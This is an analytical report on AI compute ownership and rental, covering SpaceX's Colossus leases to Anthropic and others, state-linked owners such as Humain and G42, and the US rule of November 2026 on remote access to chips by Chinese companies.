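The result is probably too high, because Epoch AI subtracts only Colossus 1 while acknowledging that Anthropic may also use part of Colossus 2. The June contract covered about 325,000 GPUs, so about 95,000 of them must be in Colossus 2. If they are all GB200s, they add 240,000 H100e and bring Anthropic's total to about 0.52 million.

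Reflection AI's share is small. At the price Google pays, about $8,400 a month per GPU, Reflection AI's $150 million a month would rent about 18,000 GPUs, or 45,000 H100e. After both deductions, SpaceXAI had about 0.8 million H100e in July, still more than the 635,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025. Renting to rivals therefore slowed the growth of the lab's computing capacity at first but did not reduce that capacity.

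A late-2026 estimate is much rougher, because Anthropic and SpaceX have not said how many GPUs the enlarged contract covers. The table estimates the number from Anthropic's additional spending, using two prices. Anthropic paid about $2,400 a month per H100e under the June terms, and Google pays about $3,300. The October column assumes that Anthropic was still paying its third-quarter average of $1.68 billion a month.

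| Million H100e | July 2026 | October 2026 | Early 2027, forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owned, Colossus 1 and 2 | 1.39 | 1.39 | about 2.1 |
| Rented to Anthropic | 0.52 | about 0.7 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Rented to Google | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Rented to Reflection AI | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Left for SpaceXAI | about 0.8 | about 0.4 | 0.5–0.7 |

The October fleet figure comes from Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2, 1.112 million H100e, and the forecast comes from Epoch's projection of 1.8 million by early 2027. If these figures are right, SpaceXAI had less compute in October than at the end of 2025. But the fleet estimate may lag behind construction. Rental prices also rose over the summer, so Anthropic's additional spending may rent fewer chips than the table assumes, which would leave more for SpaceXAI.

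Epoch AI's figure implies about 440,000 GPUs, but other counts are higher. Measured AI gives 350,000 for Colossus 2 and 200,000 for Colossus 3, while Wccftech puts all 550,000 in Colossus 2. Measured AI's power figures for the two buildings total 700 megawatts, or about 1,270 watts per GPU. A GB200 needs over 1,800 watts for its server alone, so many of the 550,000 chips were probably not yet running.

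SpaceX will need new chips to fulfil its contracts. At full delivery, its three customers would need 1.4 million to 1.6 million H100e by these estimates, at least as much as the whole October fleet. Musk planned to have more than a million GPUs running at Colossus 2 by the end of the year. But a team of rocket engineers now manages the data centres, and its different approach may slow the expansion, according to The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*. If the new chips are late, either SpaceXAI will have to give up more of its capacity or Anthropic's full delivery will slip past December.

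### The investors behind Colossus 2's chips

SpaceX owns the Colossus buildings, though it bought the first only in May 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced that it would use that building. Ownership of the chips is less simple. According to Wallstreetcn's *Musk's "Financial Skills"* (2025), the investment firm Valor Equity Partners was raising $20 billion in October 2025 for a vehicle that would buy chips for Colossus 2 and lease them to xAI, which would not own them at first. Measured AI describes a Valor fund of $5.4 billion, with $3.5 billion from the investment firm Apollo and some money from Nvidia. Valor's founder also sits on SpaceX's board.

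In November 2025, a SpaceX subsidiary sold AI equipment and leased it back. Under accounting rules, such a deal does not count as a sale if the lease gives the seller most of what an owner would have. SpaceX therefore kept the equipment on its balance sheet and recorded the money it received as debt. This debt was $4.5 billion at the end of 2025 and, after further deals, about $9 billion at the end of March 2026. In April, SpaceX added another lease, with payments of $6.6 billion over five years.

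Valor's funds thus appear to hold legal title to many of Colossus 2's GB200s, while SpaceX records the chips as its own in its accounts. This accounting supports Epoch AI's decision to credit the whole site to SpaceX's AI business. Anthropic also uses GB200s there, so Valor's funds may legally own some chips that SpaceX records as its own and Anthropic uses. SpaceX owes the lease payments even if its customers leave.

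### Rental that SpaceX can reverse

SpaceX told investors that its arrangement with Anthropic permits "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives" if it needs the chips later. Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". CoreWeave's customers, by contrast, typically commit for about five years.

The contracts' headline values therefore say little about how long a customer will use the chips. The original agreements with Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI were worth about $82 billion if they ran to the end. But Fortune (2026) reports only $14.1 billion of new cloud agreements for the quarter in which SpaceX signed them. Each customer had to stay for about six months, counting the notice period:

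6 × ($1.25 billion + $0.92 billion + $0.15 billion) = $13.9 billion

The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests SpaceX counted only the payments its customers could not avoid. The same reasoning applies to the enlarged Anthropic contract. If Anthropic left both agreements as early as possible, it would pay at most about $19 billion from December 2026 on, less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion.

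The short notice period also helped SpaceX argue that it did not have to publish its agreements with Anthropic. In late May, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether it should publish them, which it would have to do if its business depended substantially on them. SpaceX replied on 1 June that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. This argument was weaker after the third quarter, in which one customer provided more than a third of SpaceX's revenue.

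The short notice period for ending the agreements hardly affects a count by user for a single date. Anthropic's rented chips will still belong in its total on 31 December 2026, because neither side can end the agreements before then. A forecast for the end of 2027 is less certain, because SpaceX could take the chips back for Grok by that date. By the estimates above, the contract could cover 1.1 million to 1.3 million H100e, about as much as Anthropic's entire compute at the end of 2025. If SpaceX took it all back, Anthropic would lose that amount and SpaceXAI would gain it, which would shift the gap between the two labs by more than 2 million H100e but leave the owners dataset unchanged.

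SpaceX has strong reasons not to do this. It would give up about $37 billion a year, and its AI segment made its first profit in the quarter when rental income surged. It would also have to find a use for Colossus 1, which it reportedly struggled to link to its other sites. Anthropic may be more likely than SpaceX to leave, because it expects large deliveries of TPUs from 2027. SpaceX could then rent the freed chips to Google or someone else.

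Forecasters could handle this by listing reversible capacity separately within a lab's total, along with the earliest date the owner could reclaim it. For the Colossus chips in Anthropic's total, that date would be in spring 2027. For chips under a five-year take-or-pay contract, it would be years later, even if both contracts had the same nominal end date.

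## State-linked owners of AI computing capacity

The main chip owners in the five company cases are in the private sector, although government money sometimes backs their partners. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, will own part of the company that provides data centres for Anthropic, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX was one of the first named backers of Stargate. Elsewhere, governments are involved much more directly in owning the chips.

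"State-linked" can mean four things. A government may own the machines, as with many national supercomputers. It may own shares in the company that owns them. It may pay for a project, lend to it or guarantee its debts without holding shares. Or it may direct who uses the chips, whoever owns them.

State direction has to mean more than ordinary regulation. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term "interdependence sovereignty" for a government's ability to regulate the information, goods, people and capital that cross its borders. Every government has some of this power over the data centres on its territory, so a test that included it would make every data centre state-linked. A narrower test is whether the government can grant or refuse a particular user access to particular chips.

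### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), a sovereign wealth fund of about $900 billion, set up the AI company Humain in May 2025 and has paid for most of its growth, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). The state-controlled oil company Aramco owns 49% of Humain, according to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). If PIF owns the rest, the Saudi state controls Humain through two shareholders.

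The state is also a lender. In November 2026, the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Of this, $293 million is for GPUs that need about 25 megawatts of IT power, and $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could supply up to 1 gigawatt of future IT capacity, about 40 times as much.

Humain's latest plan is to install up to 84 megawatts of AI capacity, or about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). Installation was due to start in the last quarter of 2026 and continue in 2027 with a newer generation of chips. If each chip counts as 2.53 H100e, as a GB200 does, the total would be about 68,000 H100e, a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 1. The newer chips would raise that total.

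The same plan calls for 27,000 GPUs for 84 megawatts. At that ratio, 25 megawatts is enough for about 8,000 GPUs, so the state's GPU loan comes to roughly $36,500 per GPU. Epoch AI assumes a similar price for a B200 in 2025, so the loan could cover much of the cost of the chips, but probably not the servers and networks around them as well.

Of the 84 megawatts in Humain's plan, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If Humain buys the chips, a count by owner would assign all of them to a Saudi state company, while a count by user would assign about 60% to an American one. In this deal, Humain looks much like a neocloud with a state shareholder, since there is no public sign that the government will decide what the customer computes.

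Humain tries to influence where other companies do their computing. Hancock reports that Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employ staff in the country. This brings users to Saudi data centres but does not give the state control over what those users run.

It is hard to establish how much of Humain's capacity is running. Saudi data centres had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to official data, but that includes other companies and ordinary servers. Much of what Humain has announced is at an early stage. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that construction had begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. In October, Humain was still looking for a contractor for another 100-megawatt site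 in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. The 84 megawatts of planned chips are about 4% of the 2030 target.

The state's share of Humain may shrink before then. PIF wants its companies to rely less on state money, and Humain aims to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. It is also seeking $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a fund to build data centres, which those investors may partly own.

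### G42 and Khazna in the United Arab Emirates

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company whose link to the state is less clear. The state fund Mubadala took a stake in G42 in 2020 in exchange for Khazna, which builds and runs data centres. Mubadala did not disclose the size of the stake, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake are minority shareholders.

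G42's board gives better evidence of state influence than the known shareholdings do. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* identifies the chairman as Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi. Other directors include Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Sheikh Tahnoon could probably influence which customers get capacity, but his position alone does not show that he has.

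G42 in turn holds a majority of Khazna. Khazna (2025) announced that MGX and Silver Lake had become minority shareholders and that the telecom group e& had left. The state's stake is therefore diluted twice. Suppose, using invented figures, that Mubadala held 40% of G42 and G42 held 60% of Khazna. Mubadala's economic interest in Khazna through G42 would be 0.40 × 0.60, or 24%. But if 40% were enough to control G42, Mubadala would also control Khazna. A rule based on economic interest and a rule based on control can therefore classify the same company differently.

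G42's main project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. By December 2026, Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to test their equipment before regular use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Khazna was also about to hand over a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). Khazna's buildings are well ahead of Humain's new sites, but neither report says they are operating.

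Plans for the campus total 5 gigawatts, including a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The finished buildings would provide 200 megawatts, or 4% of the total. If that figure is IT power and the buildings are filled with GB200s, they will hold about 240,000 H100e. Khazna provides the buildings, but another company could own the chips.

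Hancock reports that G42 executives have held early talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. A sale could help G42 keep buying advanced chips after a US licence exemption ends in 2027. Abu Dhabi could still keep a large holding and seats on the board.

### Chinese telecom operators and an American supercomputer

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom run cloud businesses as well as telephone networks. The Chinese state controls them through state-owned parent groups, although outside investors hold shares in their listed companies. The companies, rather than a ministry, own the machines. The state also helps choose their top managers, which gives it a way to direct how they use their capacity. Outsiders can rarely tell whether it has done so for a particular cluster.

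The three operators' share of China's AI compute is also unclear. Epoch AI's figure of roughly 1 million H100e for Chinese companies at the end of 2025 includes private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, so the three operators together had less than that, probably much less.

The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is a much simpler case because the US government owns it, paid for it and decides who gets time on it. Epoch AI lists the Department of Energy as its owner, and government, universities and industry as its users. Frontier has 37,632 AMD chips, draws 40 megawatts and cost about $620 million in 2025 dollars.

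Frontier is small compared with today's AI clusters. It counts as 7,283 H100e, while a single building at Abilene holds about 127,000. Pilz and colleagues count Frontier as 14,566 H100s because they compare chips at 16-bit precision, where H100s run slower than at 8-bit but Frontier's chips do not.

| Test | Humain | G42 and Khazna | Chinese telecom operators | Frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
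| State owns the machines | No, unless through the company | No, unless through the company | No, unless through the company | Yes |
| State owns shares in the owner | Yes, a controlling stake | Yes, of undisclosed size | Yes, a controlling stake | Does not apply |
| State funds, lends or guarantees | Yes | Yes, but its share is unclear | Varies by project | Yes |
| State directs who may use the chips | No public evidence | Possible through the chairman | Possible through its control of the companies | Yes |

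The second table separates the capacity that is running from the capacity that is only planned.

| Owner | Running in late 2026 | Under way | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humain | Unclear | Up to 84 MW of Nvidia chips; 100 MW of buildings at Oxagon | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 |
| G42 and Khazna | Unclear for AI chips | 200 MW in commissioning; 100 MW near handover | 5 GW at the UAE–US AI Campus |
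| Chinese telecom operators | Part of China's 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| US Department of Energy, Frontier only | 40 MW | None | None |

### Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales

Nvidia's "sovereign AI" category, which made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025 according to Epoch AI, is closest to the test of state funding. But it is looser, because a non-US government only has to support or facilitate a project, and it could do that without paying anything, by granting a building permit or signing a diplomatic agreement. The category also excludes Frontier, the clearest case of state ownership, because the US government owns it.

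Hyperscalers accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. If none of Nvidia's sovereign AI sales went to them, sovereign projects made up about 30% of its sales to other customers. But a hyperscaler can build a data centre with a foreign government's support, so the two categories may overlap, and Nvidia's percentages for them can't safely be added together.

The overlap with neoclouds is probably larger, since companies rather than states appear to own most sovereign projects. If a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips for a national AI programme, Nvidia could count the sale as sovereign AI but would report the revenue in its accounts under "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise". Epoch AI would normally count the chips under "Other". Each count would be correct, but treating sovereign projects and neoclouds as separate groups would count the chips twice.

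CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* calls sovereign AI "ill-defined" and finds that some governments want control of all the hardware and software, while others mainly want models trained on domestic data. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI market as sovereign. It finds that these products can increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. A government can therefore buy a "sovereign" service without owning any chips.

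### How researchers code public and private owners

In their study of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues sort each system into one of three sectors. A system is "Private" if a company owns it and "Public" if a government body or university does. It is "Public/Private" if it has both private and public owners, or if a private project got more than 25% of its funding from a government.

This rule works well for Frontier but not for state-owned companies. Humain is a company, so its systems would start as "Private". State funding would probably move them to "Public/Private", but a coder would have to decide whether money from a sovereign wealth fund counts as government funding. The coder would also have to decide whether a loan that Humain must repay counts. A cluster that China Mobile paid for from its own revenue could stay "Private", even though the state controls the company.

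The rule is easier to apply to the European Union's planned AI gigafactories, computing sites of at least 100,000 H100e each. A €20 billion public fund will cover about a third of each site's capital costs, according to the European think tank interface. That is above the 25% threshold, so the sites would count as "Public/Private" even if companies owned all the chips.

Pilz and colleagues found that the private share of computing performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. Public capacity still grew 1.8-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but private capacity grew 2.7-fold. Companies also began to spend far more on single systems. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government systems.

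The public share in 2025 was probably below 15%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it covers government systems better because governments publish more about them. Suppose it included half of all public and mixed capacity but only 15% of private capacity. Correcting for this would give:

public share = (15 ÷ 0.5) ÷ (15 ÷ 0.5 + 5 ÷ 0.5 + 80 ÷ 0.15) = about 5%

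The coverage of one half is invented, but the assumptions imply overall coverage of about 17%, within the range that Pilz and colleagues give.

Counting state-owned companies as public would lower the private share. China had about 15% of the performance in the dataset in March 2025. If every Chinese system was coded "Private" and the Chinese state controlled all of them, reclassifying them as public would cut the private share from 80% to 65%. The private share would still have risen sharply since 2019, so the main finding does not depend on how Chinese companies are coded.

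Readers cannot do this recoding themselves because Epoch AI, which publishes the data, hides the names of Chinese systems to protect its sources. The sector field is filled in for 98% of the records but the owner field for only 59%. The fields for users and chip type are also filled in for about 59%, so most of the gaps are probably the anonymised Chinese systems. For these systems, readers have to accept the sector label without knowing the owner. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* now marks the dataset as deprecated and sends readers to a newer one on data centres.

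### Where the data centre is, who owns it and who makes the chips

Governments often care more about a data centre's nationality than about whether its owner is public or private. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) divide nationality into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and that of the companies that supply the chips. They apply these levels to nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market.

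The study counts cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. It found 225, of which 132 had AI chips, across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. A count of regions shows which countries have any capacity but not how much, because a region with a few thousand chips counts the same as one with hundreds of thousands. The study also covers only public clouds, so it leaves out Frontier and most captive use.

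The first 200 megawatts of the UAE–US AI Campus show how the levels can give different answers.

| Level | Answer for the campus | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | United Arab Emirates | The buildings are in Abu Dhabi |
| Owner of the data centre | United Arab Emirates | Khazna, with G42 as majority shareholder |
| Supplier of the chips | United States | G42 relies on access to American chips |

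The answer for the owner is the least certain. If an American cloud company put its own chips in Khazna's buildings and sold access to the chips, a study based on cloud providers would probably record the owner as American, even though companies in the Emirates would still own the land and buildings. As with Oracle in Abilene, the site owner and the chip owner can be different companies, and a single level for "owner" can cover only one of them.

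The sale of a majority stake in G42 to an American company could change how Khazna's computing capacity is classified, even if the chips stayed where they are. Khazna's ultimate majority owner would then be American, although Abu Dhabi might keep much of its influence.

The three levels do not record state ownership, so Humain and a privately owned Saudi company with the same chips would be classified identically. They also leave out the operator and the user. The operator can matter a great deal to a government, because building data centres at home does not guarantee sovereignty if foreign companies run them, as *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* argues. The name Stargate UAE suggests that OpenAI will be a main user of the campus, so the chips could be in the Emirates but mostly serve an American lab.

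### A separate category or an attribute of any owner

The best argument for giving state-linked owners their own category is that they may behave differently from other companies. A government can keep paying for chips that lose money, or reserve them for its own researchers and companies. CoreWeave cut back its unsecured borrowing when investors demanded yields above 16%, whereas Humain could borrow from a state fund. A separate row would also group companies with the same controlling shareholder. If the Chinese government told all three telecom operators to reserve capacity for a national project, a table listing them as independent companies would understate how much capacity the government could direct.

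But the group would be very mixed. Researchers get time on Frontier, which the government owns, while Humain plans to rent most of its next batch of chips to an American company. A forecast of rental prices should treat Humain like CoreWeave, whoever its shareholders are. Moving Humain out of the neocloud group would hide capacity that competes for the same customers as the rest of that group.

The category also needs a threshold, and a small change in shareholding near it can move a company in or out. With a cut-off at 50% of the shares, G42 can't be classified, because the size of Mubadala's stake is not public. Humain could also drop out of the category after selling shares, even if the government kept the power to appoint its managers. If any state shareholding counted, the category would include companies like Theseus, where GIC invests alongside private funds.

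If state ties were recorded as an attribute, each owner would stay in its usual group. The dataset would add the state's shareholding, its share of the funding and any known power over who uses the chips. The EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act grades sovereignty in four tiers rather than as a simple yes or no, with different requirements for European ownership and location, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*.

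Many of these fields would be blank, however, because companies rarely disclose what power a government has over their customers. Readers might take a blank to mean the government has no such power. A category is easier to fill in because a coder makes only one judgement per owner.

On balance, it is more useful to record a company's state links as an attribute and to keep a separate category for machines that governments or public universities own directly, such as Frontier. Humain would stay among the neoclouds, with a note that the state controls it. G42's entry would note that the state has a stake of unknown size and that the Deputy Ruler chairs the board. If an American company bought a majority of G42, the entry for its shareholders would change at once, but the entry for state influence should change only if there was evidence that Abu Dhabi had given up that influence.

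## Chinese companies that rent abroad, and the US rules on who counts

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents American AI chips in Malaysia. For most of 2026 it would have needed a US licence to buy those chips, but US rules let a foreign cloud company buy them and rent them to ByteDance. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for most such rentals too. It covers both state-owned and private Chinese companies because it applies based on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, regardless of who owns the shares.

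### ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would hold roughly 36,000 B200 chips in total, according to The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026). That is 72 chips per system, the same as Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack. At 2.53 H100e per chip, the cluster would provide about 91,000 H100e.

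Aolani buys the systems from Aivres, a server maker. Aolani told reporters that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. It had already been renting H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes Aolani as a company founded in late 2023 with a holding structure in the Cayman Islands. Tom's Hardware could not establish who was funding the new cluster.

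| Basis of the count | Where the cluster appears |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia's revenue by country | The country where Aivres has its headquarters, if Aivres buys directly from Nvidia |
| Chip owner | Aolani, which Epoch AI's owners dataset would place under "Other" |
| Location | Malaysia |
| Compute user | ByteDance |
| Headquarters of the user | China |

Epoch AI's users dataset has no Chinese labs, so the cluster isn't listed under a Chinese owner or user. Adding it to the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 would raise their total by about 9%.

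Other arrangements are harder to trace. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, southern Malaysia, owned by the Malaysian company YTL. The site owner, the operator and the user are therefore three different companies, and a fourth could own the chips.

The largest known campus in the area has no named chip owner. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the Johor site holds 584,000 H100e, more than half as much as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. DayOne, the Singapore company that runs it, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer. Reuters believes that customer is ByteDance, according to 황's *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (2026). About 282,000 H100e were running at Nusajaya in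 that period. If 69% of them served the same customer, that customer was using about 195,000 H100e, twice the size of the planned Aolani cluster. This figure is very rough, because DayOne has other sites and its revenue may depend more on floor space and power than on chips.

### Destination, parent, use and access

US export rules have used four tests to decide whether a transaction needs a licence, and they give different answers for the Aolani cluster.

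| Test | What it asks | Answer for the Aolani cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destination | Which country will the chips go to? | Malaysia |
| Ultimate parent | Where is the headquarters of the company at the top of the buyer's ownership chain? | Apparently outside China |
| End use | What will the chips do? | Not public |
| Remote access | Who will use the chips over a network? | ByteDance, based in China |

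The destination test covers chips shipped to Shanghai, but by itself it would let a Chinese company buy chips through a Malaysian subsidiary and install them in Johor. The ultimate-parent test prevents that, because it counts the subsidiary as Chinese wherever it is registered. Before November 2026, neither test stopped Aolani's rentals to ByteDance, because Malaysia was not a restricted destination and Aolani was not known to have a Chinese parent.

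The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had also decided that renting out computing power was not an export. It took this position on cloud computing in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI was therefore correct in early 2026 when it described offshore rental as permitted.

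### The rule of November 2026

The new rule adds a remote-access test to the existing controls on hardware. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives a company with a Chinese parent access to a "significant volume" of computing power. This includes indirect access, such as ByteDance renting through a reseller. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

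"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI, so:

threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) = about 760 H100s

That is roughly 300 GB200s, or just over four racks. The planned Aolani cluster is about 120 times as large. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network. An operator therefore can't easily stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.

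The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Existing rentals can therefore continue without a licence in early December 2026. BIS will judge applications case by case.

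The consequences for Aolani depend on when its chips arrived. Any that were serving ByteDance before the rule took effect fall under the 90-day provision. Blackwells that had not yet shipped need a licence for two reasons, the second being that the rule adds Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require one. Companies with a US parent are exempt from the destination requirement as long as the supplier reports to the government. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly.

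This exemption does not cover the remote-access test. Oracle, which has ByteDance as a cloud customer, can bring chips into Malaysia without a destination licence, but it needs a licence to give ByteDance access to more than about 760 H100e from its data centres there. Whether the owner is American or Malaysian therefore matters if the user is a Malaysian bank, for example, but not if the user is Chinese.

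#### Recommenders and data centres on American soil

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social networks, on the grounds that they do not threaten national security in the same way. This matters for ByteDance because TikTok depends on a recommender. The remote-access test would not require a licence if ByteDance used the whole Aolani cluster to recommend videos to TikTok users, but it would if ByteDance used the same chips to train a chatbot.

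The two uses are as hard to tell apart here as they are at Meta, and an operator can switch chips from one to the other without changing the hardware. Epoch AI could express its doubt about Meta as a wide interval, but BIS needs a definite answer for each licence.

The other large exception is for chips that stay in the United States, because the rule regulates only exports, re-exports and transfers of chips abroad. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres under both the Biden and Trump administrations. ByteDance could therefore need a licence to train a model in Johor but not in Texas.

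This makes some sense, because American courts and officials have direct authority over a data centre in the US, whereas BIS mostly influences one in Malaysia through future chip shipments. But if the concern is what a Chinese developer can compute, the location of the chips should make little difference.

### Earlier rules and bills still in Congress

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, relied much more on destination. It put countries into tiers and limited how much computing capacity most of them could import. A country's limit would have applied to chips for local companies as well as for Chinese tenants. After protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, though Morrison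 Foerster notes that a few of the Diffusion Rule's provisions survive.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have applied to American providers and their foreign resellers, so it probably would not have covered Aolani, a foreign company that buys its own chips.

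In September 2024, the department proposed requiring American companies to report regularly if they had a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. The proposal applied to owners, so Oracle would have had to report a campus like Abilene. It relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule, though the evidence for the customer-identification rule is indirect. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Such a bill would be less necessary if providers already had to identify and report their foreign customers.

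The November rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and the other listed countries to identify their end users, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The earlier proposal on customer identification, from 2024, concerned American providers.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill from Representative Michael Lawler, would extend export-control law to remote access. Tang reported in November that it had passed the House but not the Senate. The Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis than a rule that depends on hardware shipments, and might let it regulate rentals inside the United States.

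| Measure | Main test | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence for chip sales to companies with a Chinese parent | Ultimate parent | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Destination | Never enforced; rescinded on 19 November 2026 |
| Customer identification by US cloud companies, proposed January 2024 | Identity of the renter | Apparently never made final |
| Reports on large clusters, proposed September 2024 | Ownership of the cluster | Apparently never made final; its executive order revoked |
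| Remote Access Security Act | Remote access | Passed by the House only |
| Cloud Security Act | Suspected misuse by a renter | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Rule on remote access, November 2026 | Remote access, with tests of parent, use and destination | In force; existing rentals have until 17 February 2027 |

The November rule could still change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. In the rule, BIS also makes assertions about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". If BIS acted on these assertions, companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could face penalties.

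### Why regulate access as well as ownership

A developer can train the same model on 36,000 rented chips as on 36,000 chips it owns. Controls that cover only ownership therefore make computing more expensive and less convenient for Chinese companies, but do not deny it to them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, objected to rivals "simply renting what they can't buy". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that access to enough computing power, wherever the chips are, could help a country develop weapons or run cyberattacks.

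Rental gives the United States some control that a sale would not, because the chips stay outside China and the owner can cut off a customer. Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that the export rules allowed clouds outside restricted countries "by design". The 90-day deadline shows that this control is real, since BIS could not have withdrawn the chips if they were in Shanghai. But the control applies only to future use. Once ByteDance has trained a model in Malaysia, it can copy the model to China, and ending the rental will not get it back. I think this is the strongest argument for requiring permission before training starts.

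ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs some form of customer identification even if it does not want to block anyone, because it cannot otherwise know how Chinese companies use American chips or get around existing rules. This argument supports reporting requirements rather than licences, and it applies equally to data centres in the United States.

#### Cost and privacy

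Suppliers, data centres and foundries must now check whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A small neocloud may not have the lawyers for this work that a hyperscaler already has. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This could leave chips idle in one part while customers wait for capacity in the other.

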